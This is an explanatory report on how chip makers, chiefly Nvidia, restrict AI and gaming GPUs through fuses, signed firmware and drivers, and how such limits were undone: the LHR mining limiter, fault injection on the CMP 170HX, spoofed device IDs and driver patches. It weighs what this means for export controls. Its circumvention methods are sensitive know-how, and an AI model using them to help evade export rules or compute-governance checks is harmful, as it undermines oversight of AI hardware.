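# Firmware-enforced performance limits on AI chips and the risk of unlocking them

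## What a performance-limited AI chip is

A performance-limited chip is a processor that its maker restricted before sale, so it does less than its working silicon could. The restriction is called a performance limit, and removing it later without the maker's consent is called unlocking. Nvidia, the American designer of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run much of the world's AI, added a limiter to gaming cards in 2021 to deter cryptocurrency miners. Since 2022 it has also made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, which are reduced versions of chips that US export rules keep it from selling there.

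### One die, many products

The piece of silicon in a chip is called a die. An Nvidia die for AI consists largely of many copies of one block, the streaming multiprocessor (SM). Each SM contains tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic used in AI. The GA100 die is a useful example because Nvidia has built very different products on it and a hobbyist has since unlocked one of them. The die measures 826 square millimetres and holds 54.2 billion transistors and 128 SMs (NVIDIA, 2020). Nvidia designed it for the A100, a data-centre chip that has only 108 of the 128 SMs switched on.

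Defects probably explain most of the gap. Many dies this large leave the factory with a flaw, and a maker that sold only perfect ones would discard much of its output. Because an A100 needs only 108 SMs, a die with a few defective ones can still be sold as an A100. Sorting dies this way is called binning. *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, the Tom's Hardware launch report, took the low count (about 85% of the SMs, against 95% on the previous generation's V100) as a sign of poor manufacturing yield and speculated that Nvidia was saving its best dies for later products. But binning also disables working silicon. Every A100 has 108 SMs enabled, so a die with three defective SMs has seventeen others disabled that may work perfectly well.

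Makers also switch off working units to keep price classes apart. *Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) describes manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output so they can charge customers different prices, and argues that this can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. The standard example, retold in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), is a laser printer that IBM released in 1990. It was half as fast as the existing model and much cheaper, and *PC Magazine* discovered that it was the same machine with a few extra chips to slow it down. *Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) uses the word "crimping" for cases where two versions differ only because the maker has disabled features in one of them. Crimping saves the maker the cost of a second design, but it also tempts customers to undo the damage and get the expensive version at the cheap price.

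Outsiders find it hard to tell a bin from a price class. In 2021 Nvidia introduced the CMP 170HX, a card for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which uses the GA100 die with 70 SMs switched on. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's CMP170HX in the Wild With 164 MHps of Ethereum Mining Performance* suggested at the time that Nvidia was using defective dies that could not become A100s. Ernicke reported in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* in November 2026 that the 8-gigabyte version carries 80 gigabytes of memory in the package. A developer who writes under the name Kate unlocked ten of these cards; nine delivered all 80 gigabytes and the tenth delivered 64. Ernicke cautions that the result cannot settle whether Nvidia restricted a given card because of defects, pricing or both. Ten cards are also a small sample, but if broken memory had been the main reason for the limit, one would not expect nine of them to deliver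 the full 80 gigabytes.

Chip makers also limit performance to comply with export law. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) found that Nvidia had designed three new chips for China to sit right at the permitted peak performance and density. Unlocking may recover more from such chips than from binned ones, because yields tend to improve as a factory gains experience with a design, while the legal limit stays the same. A maker that cuts down a mature die to meet the limit is therefore probably disabling mostly units that work.

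The practice extends beyond old or restricted products. Nvidia enabled 96 of the 128 megabytes of cache on the die in its RTX 5090, a current gaming card, according to AleksandarK's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration*.

### What a maker can limit

A chip's peak arithmetic speed is a product of three things:

peak operations per second = number of SMs × operations per SM per clock cycle × clock frequency

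On the A100, each SM has four tensor cores, and each tensor core does 256 multiply-adds on 16-bit numbers per cycle. A multiply-add counts as two operations, so one SM does 2,048 operations per cycle and the chip's 108 SMs do 221,184. Nvidia's quoted peak of 312 trillion operations per second therefore implies a clock of about 1.41 billion cycles per second. Halving the number of SMs, the operations each SM does per cycle, or the clock speed would halve the peak.

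A maker can also limit a chip more selectively than by switching off SMs. It can leave them on and slow them down, even for one number format and not another. *Cheaper way to go 1T vram*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gives benchmarks from July 2026 of eight unlocked CMP 170HX cards. On ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the unlocked card reached 12.6 trillion operations per second, against 0.39 trillion for the locked one. The higher figure is what 70 SMs should give at the A100's clock speed, so the limit had slowed each SM by a factor of 32. Part of the limit remained after unlocking. 8-bit arithmetic still ran at about a quarter of the 16-bit speed, whereas an A100 runs it at twice the 16-bit speed.

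Nvidia bases its quoted peak performance on the boost clock, a speed the chip holds only while it stays within its power and temperature limits. A power cap can therefore slow the chip on long jobs without changing the peak on its datasheet.

Memory has a capacity and a bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read it. AI chips mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the maker stacks beside the die in the same package. Nvidia cut the mining card's capacity by nine tenths but barely reduced its bandwidth, because Ethereum mining depends on bandwidth. In *All GB/s without FLOPS*, niconiconi measured 1,355 gigabytes per second on one of these cards, close to the A100's level.

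NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, carries 600 gigabytes per second in total on the A100. A separate link connects the chip to the host computer, and it runs at about 1 gigabyte per second on the CMP 170HX, compared with 31.5 on the A100.

Which of these limits hurts depends on the job. Training a model, and reading in a user's prompt (prefill), are bound by arithmetic, because the chip uses each number it fetches many times over. Writing the answer one word fragment at a time (decode) is bound by memory, as *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) explains, especially with few users at once. The usual way to make this exact is the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out:

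achievable speed ≤ the smaller of P and B × I

Here P is peak arithmetic, B is memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte it reads. The A100 launched with a bandwidth of 1,555 gigabytes per second, so the two ceilings meet at 312 trillion ÷ 1.555 trillion, or about 200 operations per byte. Suppose the chip is writing one answer for one user, with a model stored in 16-bit numbers. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte, so the chip performs about 1.6 trillion operations per second, half a percent of its peak. In this simple picture, Nvidia could switch off half the SMs without slowing the answer, but halving the bandwidth would double the wait.

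When a chip serves many users together, it does more computation for each read of the weights, so arithmetic speed is more likely to be the limit. Serving users together doesn't reduce the work of reading the key-value cache, the data stored for each conversation, which the chip must reread for every token it generates. Cutting a chip's arithmetic speed while leaving its memory unchanged therefore makes it poor at training but still good at running models. The H20 is such a chip. The think tank IFP says it is slow for training but 20% faster than the much more powerful H100 at running models.

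Memory capacity acts mostly as a threshold, since a chip either can or can't hold a given model. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) points out that the model determines how much memory a buyer needs. At two bytes per weight, 8 gigabytes hold at most 4 billion weights and 80 gigabytes hold 40 billion, with no room left for the cache. A larger model has to be split across several chips, which makes the links between them important. Large training runs need high bandwidth because the chips exchange so much data. For running models, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that the delay on each message matters more.

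### Where a limit sits

How well a limit lasts depends less on what it restricts than on where the maker put it.

| Place | What it is | Who can change it after sale | What a change takes in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host driver | Software on the host computer that operates the chip | The maker, and the owner, who controls that computer | Altered or substitute software |
| Signed firmware | Code for the chip's own control processors, which the chip accepts only with the maker's cryptographic signature | The maker; the owner only through a flaw | A bug in the signature check, a stolen signing key, or an old flawed version that the chip still accepts |
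| Fuses | One-time-programmable bits on the die, which the chip reads at power-on | By design, nobody | Making the chip misread or override the bits, or altering the die physically |
| Absence | The unit or memory is missing or dead | Nobody, short of replacing parts | New hardware |

The difference between firmware and fuse limits mattered in February 2025, when some new graphics cards turned out to have fewer working rendering units than advertised. TechPowerUp (2025) hoped the cause was a bug in the driver or in the video BIOS, the card's start-up firmware, because owners could fix that with an update. If Nvidia had disabled the units with fuses, the site thought a repair in the field unlikely, partly because a repair tool would reveal how to enable the same units in other products. A maker therefore has a commercial reason to make such limits irreversible.

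The "nobody" in the table may be wrong. A reader who had worked on chips, commenting on Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (2024), recalled setting one-time bits at the factory test and saw no way to undo them. Two years later, Kate got past the fuse settings on the same card using fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip, here with brief voltage drops, so that it misreads data or skips a check. Ernicke notes that a modified driver or BIOS would not have been enough. No attack can restore a unit that is defective or was never built into the chip.

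### How export rules measure a chip

US officials need one number for chips of very different designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) keeps the same definition:

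TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because datasheets count each multiply-add as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The value for a chip with several processing units is the sum of the units' values.

The A100 does 156 trillion 16-bit multiply-adds per second, or 312 trillion operations, and 312 × 16 = 4,992. At 8 bits its speed doubles to 624 trillion operations per second, and 624 × 8 is again 4,992. When formats give different results, the highest result counts. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but the Bureau counts only dense matrices.

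Performance density relates the same number to the size of the silicon:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

The applicable die area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes. The A100 has a total processing performance of 4,992 and an applicable die area of 826 mm², so its performance density is about 6.04. Its total processing performance and performance density are just above the US rules' thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92, respectively.

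Switched-off SMs still take up area, so disabling them lowers both a chip's TPP and its density. With all 128 SMs on, at the same clock, the GA100 die would have a TPP of about 5,900 and a density of 7.2. The same die with 70 SMs on at full speed would have a TPP of about 3,200 and a density of 3.9.

Neither formula includes memory or links. The Bureau also counted link speed until 2023, but dropped it after Nvidia had designed its first chips for China around that parameter, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) introduced memory bandwidth as a criterion and eased the licensing policy for some sales to China. The rule requires an independent laboratory to confirm a chip's capabilities before export, which it may do by testing a sample from each batch. This test measures only the chip's performance at the time. A limited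 chip's restorable performance, which is what it could deliver if every removable limit were gone, can be much higher.

### Who might unlock a chip

Hobbyists have one or a few cards, ordinary electronics tools and plenty of patience, and they publish what they find. They want capable hardware at a low price. The *Hackaday* piece is about electromagnetic simulations, and the forum thread is about running large language models at home. An unlocked mining card has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on an RTX 5090. Kate's method involves soldering and between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts. A mistake can ruin the card, but someone working for fun may accept the effort and the risk.

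A company with a data centre has engineers and money, but it needs an unlocking method that works on thousands of chips and keeps them reliable for years. It might also lose the manufacturer's support. The more chips it has, the more it gains from unlocking them. IFP counted orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for 1.3 million H20s, worth more than $16 billion. A 10% performance gain across that many chips would be equivalent to 130,000 extra ones. There is little evidence that companies already do this. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* described A100s with 124 SMs enabled instead of 108, but left open whether they were Nvidia's own experiments or someone's clandestine modification.

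A state laboratory can use equipment that images and alters individual structures on a die, and it can destroy as many chips as it needs to understand one. It could also try to steal a signing key. The Bureau of Industry and Security says China wants to use advanced chips, and the AI models trained on them, to surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. If a state laboratory found a way to unlock the chips, it would have no reason to publish the method, and it could pass it to the companies that own the chips instead of unlocking many itself.

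All these owners have physical possession of the chip. They can open the package, repeat a test ten thousand times, and keep the machine off any network, so that no update from Nvidia reaches it. Export rules that permit the sale of limited chips depend on the chips staying limited under these conditions, and so would any future agreement that counts computing power by what chips can do when sold.

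## How Nvidia's crypto-mining limiter worked and was undone

In February 2021, Nvidia introduced the Lite Hash Rate (LHR) limiter on GeForce gaming cards to make them worse at mining Ethereum. Many owners could earn money by getting past the limiter, and it began to fail within three weeks. By late May 2022, miners could run almost every limited card at 90 to 100% of its full mining speed.

### Why Nvidia wanted a limiter

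Cryptocurrency prices were at record highs in early 2021, and a single RTX 3090, then Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn a miner about $15 a day. *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* (Smith and Cutress, 2021) reported that professional miners were buying cards by the pallet, sometimes directly from distributors, which left gamers with empty shelves and high prices. Nvidia could sell every card it made whether or not miners were buying, but it had reason to worry that when mining stopped paying, miners would sell their used cards to gamers, and those cards would compete with new ones. This last happened in 2018, and it hurt both Nvidia and its rival AMD.

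*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response on 18 February. The RTX 3060, due on sale a week later at $329, would mine Ethereum at about half its unrestricted speed. Miners could instead buy a new line of mining processors, the CMP cards, which later included the CMP 170HX. These have no display outputs, so they could never flood the used market for gaming cards. Nvidia did not try to limit cards it had already sold, whose owners could have avoided a limit by keeping their old drivers.

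### What the limiter looked for

To mine Ethereum, a computer combined a proposed block of transactions with a trial number and computed a hash, a scrambled value of fixed length. If the hash fell below a target, the miner earned a reward; otherwise the computer tried another number. Miners measured a card's speed, or hash rate, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

Ethereum's designers made this work depend on memory. Each hash took 64 reads of 128 bytes from a dataset of more than 4 gigabytes, and what the card found in one read determined where it had to read next. That is 8,192 bytes per hash, which puts a ceiling on the speed:

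hash rate ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

An RTX 3080 mining at 98 MH/s was therefore reading about 803 gigabytes per second. That is above Nvidia's rating of 760, but miners commonly ran the memory faster than its rating. By the same formula, the CMP 170HX's measured bandwidth of 1,355 gigabytes per second allows 165 MH/s, and the card mined at 164.

A miner jumps around a huge dataset at full memory speed for days, whereas games usually do a lot of arithmetic and reuse much of the data they fetch. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought the mining pattern was rather easy to distinguish from games and even from other computing jobs, and had never seen the limiter trigger on anything else. Wuebbling wrote only that the driver detects "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm, and Nvidia has not published the details. The first version seems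 to have needed some time to detect mining. According to TechPowerUp, an RTX 3060 started a mining job at about 40 MH/s and then slowed down.

A false alarm in March 2021 showed how narrow the limiter's detection was. An anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of RTX 3060s running at 45 MH/s, and several publications reported that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) found that the cards had been mining Conflux, a currency Nvidia didn't limit, and that they reached only 25 MH/s on Ethereum.

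### Nvidia's claim that owners could not remove it

Smith and Cutress warned on the day of the announcement that a block in the driver was extremely vulnerable, because miners needed to hack only one driver and could then use it on every RTX 3060. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* reproduces a reply to Smith from Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at Nvidia, who said it was "not just a driver thing". Del Rizzo described a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS. Nvidia had first told journalists that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports the company's later, more careful claim that end users could not remove it from the driver.

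The handshake relied on cryptographic signatures, so the card would reject a driver or BIOS that a miner had edited. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert consulted by The Block, concluded that only an Nvidia employee with a signed BIOS and a new driver could get around it.

### Nvidia's own driver, March 2021

Within four days, news broke that Nvidia had released such a driver itself. This test version, for developers and members of Microsoft's Windows Insider programme, lacked part of the throttling code. Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* confirmed that an RTX 3060 could exceed 50 MH/s with it. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

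Withdrawing the driver did little good, because people already had copies. Smith (2021) pointed out in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the card accepted the driver because Nvidia's signature on it was genuine, and that the driver had no expiry date. The mistake could have been worse for Nvidia, but the driver ran only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux. The driver also still checked the width of the card's connection to the host computer, which is often narrow in mining rigs that hold many cards.

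TechPowerUp took the episode as proof that the limiter had been purely driver-based, despite what Nvidia had said. That may go too far, since the handshake could have worked exactly as Del Rizzo described. The handshake correctly established that the driver came from Nvidia, but the signature couldn't show whether the driver contained a limiter, and the chip evidently had no complete limiter of its own.

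Nvidia responded with a revised RTX 3060, which began shipping in mid-May 2021. Its BIOS blocked drivers older than a certain version, so the card could not use the leaked one. This is a form of rollback protection, which stops a chip from loading an older, flawed version of its code. The protection worked in a test by the site Expreview, where the revised card mined at about 21 MH/s from the start of the job. The RTX 3060s that Nvidia had already sold could still use the leaked driver.

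At the end of May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards. These models had originally gone on sale at full speed, so Nvidia had its partners put "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on the box, as Wuebbling explained in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*. Nvidia left out the RTX 3090, whose $1,500 price took miners longer to earn back.

### Seventy per cent, and a use for the rest

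Miners partly bypassed the limiter on the new cards in less than three months. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a new version of the mining program NBMiner ran them at 68 to 70% of full speed instead of 50%, which could earn miners up to 40% more from the same card. The hardware site Notebookcheck noted that the program worked with Nvidia's latest drivers on both Windows and Linux, so miners didn't need a leaked driver or a modified BIOS. NBMiner apparently worked around the limiter without removing it. It may have restricted its mining just enough to avoid triggering the limiter, which would fit the ceiling of about 70%, but this is a guess from the numbers.

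Another program, T-Rex, used the remaining 30% of the card's capacity to mine a second currency alongside Ethereum. This worked because the limiter targeted only Ethereum. The card still mined less Ethereum than an unlimited one.

Nvidia responded with new drivers. By February 2022, these had again reduced the RTX 3080 Ti, another limited card, to about 60 MH/s, roughly half its full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Utility Supposedly Restores Full Mining Performance on Nvidia GPUs*. But miners who already had a suitable older driver could decline the update, because the BIOS check only required a minimum driver version.

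### The fake unlocker and the LAPSUS$ theft

The same Tom's Hardware article covered a tool that a developer calling himself Sergey said would unlock the card's full speed by modifying its BIOS and installing altered drivers. This would have meant defeating the signature checks that Nvidia had advertised. On 23 February the site added a warning that the installer appeared to infect a Windows service, and removed its links to the tool. PC Gamer's *That tool that was supposed to unlock the full hash rate* confirmed that the tool was malware and that the limiter remained intact.

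The same day, intruders broke into Nvidia's network. LAPSUS$, a loosely organised extortion group that included teenagers, claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. It threatened to publish hardware files unless Nvidia issued firmware removing the limiter from all its 30-series cards. Nvidia refused. PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported that the group then leaked the credentials of more than 71,000 employees. The group also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source "from now on and forever", and offered to sell a bypass for $1 million. Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs* quoted the group's sales pitch that the bypass needed no change to the card's firmware.

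The $1 million price looks high. An RTX 3080 Ti at full speed earned about $3.50 a day, and free software with the right driver already reached 70% of that, so a complete unlock added roughly a dollar per card per day. A miner with 10,000 such cards would have needed about three months to recover the price. In *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*, Tom's Hardware doubted that even a large operation would pay, partly because Ethereum was due to abandon mining later that year.

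It is unclear whether the bypass ever existed. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, describes the demand and the offer without naming Nvidia in its text. The FBI told the Board that it knew of no sales of stolen data by LAPSUS$ and had found no evidence that anyone had paid a ransom, though another expert had seen some victims pay. The group released about 150 gigabytes of the stolen data, including two code-signing certificates that criminals later used to sign malware. Windows uses such certificates to check who published a program, and they are separate from the keys a graphics card uses to check its own firmware.

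### The full unlock, May 2022

On 7 May 2022, the mining company NiceHash announced that its QuickMiner program could fully unlock LHR cards (The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) gives the date). Two tests on the RTX 3080 Ti support the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* measured 108 to 110 MH/s, up from 77, and went no higher because the memory had reached 108 degrees Celsius. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* reported that the Polish site Benchmark.pl got 117 MH/s, up from between 85 and 88. The earlier figures are 70 to 75% of the later ones, so they probably include the partial workarounds. For miners who already used those workarounds, the full unlock raised the hash rate by between a third and two fifths. A couple of RTX 3060 owners reported no improvement.

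NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably to make a fix harder, according to Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock*. The unlock came ten weeks after the LAPSUS$ theft, and the secrecy makes it hard to rule out that stolen data helped. But mining programs had been improving on LHR cards since the previous August without any stolen data.

Two cards from 2022 had a third version of the limiter, which still worked. When Tom's Hardware tried QuickMiner on one of them, the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, it got only 65 MH/s. On 19 May, NiceHash released a version that reached 90% on these cards too (TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022)). The third version had lasted less than five months. Nvidia labelled its boxes only "LHR", without a version number, but Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050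 and 3080 12GB* sorts the cards by version as follows.

| Version | Cards | Introduced | Best Ethereum speed by late May 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LHRv1 | First RTX 3060 | February 2021 | 100% |
| LHRv2 | Revised RTX 3060; newly made RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 10-gigabyte 3080; all RTX 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti | From May 2021 | 100% |
| LHRv3 | RTX 3050; 12-gigabyte RTX 3080 | 2022 | About 90% |

### Did it keep cards away from miners?

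The limiter probably deterred few miners. Notebookcheck's *Crypto miners reveal Nvidia's LHR solution to get GeForce RTX 30 series* summarises a PCMag investigation, which found that many miners had bought limited cards anyway. Smith put the profit from an unlimited RTX 3060 at about $5 a day in March 2021. Half of that would still have paid back the $329 list price in a little over four months, which helps explain why miners bought the limited cards.

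HotHardware's *That Sketchy NVIDIA RTX LHR Unlocker Tool* cites one quarter in which Nvidia took in $3.42 billion from gaming products and only $24 million from its dedicated mining processors (CMPs). If the limiter had driven miners to CMPs, one would expect CMP revenue to be higher. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the CMP cards were a poor deal. The fastest of the first four mined at 86 MH/s on 320 watts, while an RTX 3080 mined at 98 MH/s on 224 watts and the owner could later sell it to a gamer.

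Card prices fell in 2022, but they were already falling before NiceHash's announcement, and cryptocurrency prices were falling too. Harmer (2022), in *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined*, thought the limiter's effect on prices was difficult to assess. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, which left the limiter without a purpose.

### Why it was hard to make the limiter hold

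A limiter like this has to resist removal and recognise when to act. In the comments under Smith and Cutress's article, Billy Tallis argued that recognising when to act was the harder problem. A chip maker that wants to prevent overclocking can measure the clock frequency, but there is no comparable way to measure a program's purpose.

Another commenter, Butterfish, replied that Ethereum was an unusually easy target. A virus writer can rewrite a virus at will, but everyone who mines a currency has to compute the same function, and changing that function can split the currency in two. I think the history partly supports both arguments. Miners always had to read 8,192 bytes per hash, but they could change the pace of the reads and the other work that the card did alongside them.

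Researchers had described this weakness before Nvidia built its limiter, in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019).

 Their method recognises mining from the event counters built into modern processors, and they conceded that a miner could perform extra operations to disguise the pattern. Their argument was that the disguise would cost so much speed that mining would become less attractive. On a limited card the trade-off is different. If the full rate is R, the limiter leaves R/2, and a disguise that wastes a fraction c of the card's effort leaves (1 − c)R. The disguise pays whenever

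(1 − c)R > R/2, that is, whenever c < 1/2

NBMiner's 70% corresponds to a c of about 0.3, well below the point where disguising the mining would stop being worthwhile. A harsher limiter wouldn't have helped. If Nvidia had cut the rate to a tenth, even a disguise that wasted 80% of the card's effort would have been worth using. A more sensitive detector would eventually have slowed down a legitimate game or simulation.

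The card kept its full capacity under the limiter because gamers had paid for it. Mining software that completely escaped detection could therefore run at full speed, and NiceHash came close to that on most cards.

### How far the case carries over to export chips

Unlike LHR, the limits on most export chips apply to every program. A disabled SM does no work for any of them, and a slowed link is slow whatever data crosses it, so the owner gains nothing by disguising the job. To get the performance back, the owner has to defeat the lock itself, and LHR offers little evidence about how hard that is. The one tool publicly advertised as rewriting the BIOS was malware, and LAPSUS$ never published its bypass. NBMiner and QuickMiner were ordinary programs that ran with Nvidia's signed firmware still in place, and as far as outsiders can tell, the signature checks were never defeated.

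Other parts of the story apply better to AI chips. Nvidia's engineers had a driver without the full limiter for their own work, and a single release mistake made a correctly signed copy public. Any maker that limits chips in software is likely to keep similar internal versions. Nvidia's assurances also deserve some caution. It later said that users could not program the A800 to exceed the permitted speed, but it had been just as confident about the RTX 3060. Some limits on cards useful for AI could be removed by changing the driver. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) describes how the start-up Tiny Corp released a modified driver that restored direct communication between RTX 4090s.

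LHR was bypassed by makers of mining software who were competing for customers, for gains of a few dollars per card per day. Once someone found a software workaround, every owner could download it, and unlocking the thousandth card took no more effort than unlocking the first. A company with thousands of export chips has far more to gain from a workaround than the miners did.

Still, more than fourteen months passed between the RTX 3060's launch and the first full unlock that worked across most of the range, and for much of that period miners lost around 30% of their speed. A similar lock might be enough for a government that mainly wants to slow a rival down for a year, but it would be a poor basis for an agreement that requires counting the same chips for five or ten years.

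LHR most closely resembles a different proposal, in which chips would detect and restrict particular AI workloads, such as large training runs, while leaving other uses alone. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters that such detection might rely on. AI workloads are also harder to identify than Ethereum mining. Miners all had to compute one fixed function, whereas an AI developer can change the model's design, the number format and how the job is divided among chips, and still get a useful model.

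## Limits set by drivers and signed firmware

Nvidia's signature checks apparently held throughout the attacks on the mining limiter. In the summer of 2026, researchers got past such checks on the CMP 170HX without forging a signature. That October, hobbyists removed a speed limit from three generations of gaming cards without changing the firmware. Both unlocks depended on how an Nvidia chip starts up and which parts of that process the chip checks.

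### How an Nvidia chip starts

Besides its SMs, an Nvidia GPU contains several small control processors that set up the memory, manage power and check firmware. The Linux kernel documentation page *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, written for developers of an open-source Nvidia driver, describes how these processors start on chips up to the Ampere generation, which includes the A100, the CMP 170HX and the RTX 30 gaming cards.

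At power-on, the chip reads its fuses and a control processor runs the boot ROM, a short program built into the die. Nobody, including Nvidia, can change this program after manufacture.

The boot ROM then checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs it only if the signature is valid. On Ampere cards, this firmware is stored in the same memory chip as the card's BIOS. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, this firmware runs after every reset and checks and loads the firmware for other control processors before the host computer loads a driver.

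Firmware that the boot ROM has checked runs at the highest of three privilege levels, where it "has access to pretty much everything on the chip", according to the Linux kernel documentation. Firmware at the lower levels has less access and can't, for example, open a protected region of memory that holds power management data.

The firmware also writes settings into registers, which are small storage cells that control how the chip operates. A register might limit how fast a unit carries out a certain instruction. Most registers lose their contents when the power goes off, so the firmware must rewrite them at each start.

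Finally, the operating system loads the driver, which hands the chip more signed firmware. On an Ampere chip, the boot ROM checks a small loader, and the loader then checks and starts the main system firmware at a lower privilege level. So each stage vouches for the next:

boot ROM → top-level signed firmware → all other firmware

The driver itself is outside this chain. It runs on the host computer's processor, and the boot ROM never checks it.

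Nvidia simplified the process in its next data-centre generation, Hopper, which includes the H800 and H20, by using fewer separate programs, which leaves fewer places for a mistake. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor that begins running its own boot ROM as soon as the chip has power. Once it is ready, the driver sends it one message containing the next firmware's location and signature. The security processor checks and starts that firmware, which then checks and starts the main system firmware.

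The same security processor manages stored settings, including virtualisation mode and NVLink configuration. Each setting has a current value and a saved value that takes effect at the next start, and software can change the settings without new firmware. It is unclear whether Nvidia uses such settings to limit any export chip.

| Step | What happens | Limits that act here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | The boot ROM starts and the chip reads its fuses | Number of SMs switched on |
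| Signed firmware | The boot ROM checks the first firmware, which checks and loads the rest | Most of the memory and arithmetic limits on the CMP 170HX |
| Settings | The start-up process leaves operating settings in registers | Half-speed tensor cores on gaming cards |
| Host driver | The driver takes control and hands over more signed firmware | Virtualisation and direct card-to-card transfer on gaming cards; much of the mining limiter |

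### What a signature check protects

To sign firmware, Nvidia first computes a hash of the code, which changes if anyone alters even one bit. It then combines the hash with a private key to produce the signature. The Ampere firmware uses a common scheme called RSA, with signatures of 384 bytes, or 3,072 bits. Leaving out some padding, the chip accepts the code only if

sᵉ mod N = H(code)

Here s is the signature, H(code) is the hash, and N and e make up the public key. Anyone can check this equation, but finding an s that satisfies it for new code requires the private key. If an owner edits the firmware to raise a limit, the hash changes, the old signature is no longer valid, and the chip will not run the edited version.

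The signature check covers only the code, not the data that the code later receives from the host computer, which belongs to the owner. If a signed program has a bug that makes it mishandle unexpected input, the owner can send it such input and take control of it while it runs, even though Nvidia wrote the program and the chip checked it correctly. Such a bug is especially serious in top-level firmware, which can change almost anything on the chip.

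A signature check also doesn't account for a program's age. A flawed program that Nvidia signed in 2021 still has a mathematically valid signature in 2026, even if Nvidia has since released a corrected version. To block the old version, a chip needs rollback protection as well as a signature check.

### Locks that existed only in the driver

A limit in the driver is the easiest kind to remove, because the owner decides which driver the computer runs. Nvidia used such a limit to restrict virtualisation, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, to certain professional and data-centre cards. In 2021, IBTimes reported that enthusiasts had made virtualisation work on GeForce gaming cards.

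Every card reports an identification number to the host computer, and Nvidia's driver used this number to decide whether to allow virtualisation. The enthusiasts' modification gave the driver the number of a supported card instead. It worked for cards built on five dies from three generations, though only under Linux. The gaming cards were already capable of virtualisation, so the modification didn't need to change anything on the card.

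The lock on direct transfer between cards is more relevant to export rules because it limited a link between chips. A model that is too large for one card must be split across several. One common method, tensor parallelism, gives each card a part of every layer, so the cards have to exchange partial results constantly. *patching nvidias driver and vllm to enable p2p on consumer gpus* (2026) explains that without direct transfer, this data has to pass through the host's processor and memory. The detour adds delay and wastes some of the capacity of the cards' connections. According to the article, the RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 all have hardware that supports direct transfer, but Nvidia blocks it in the driver to steer buyers towards professional cards.

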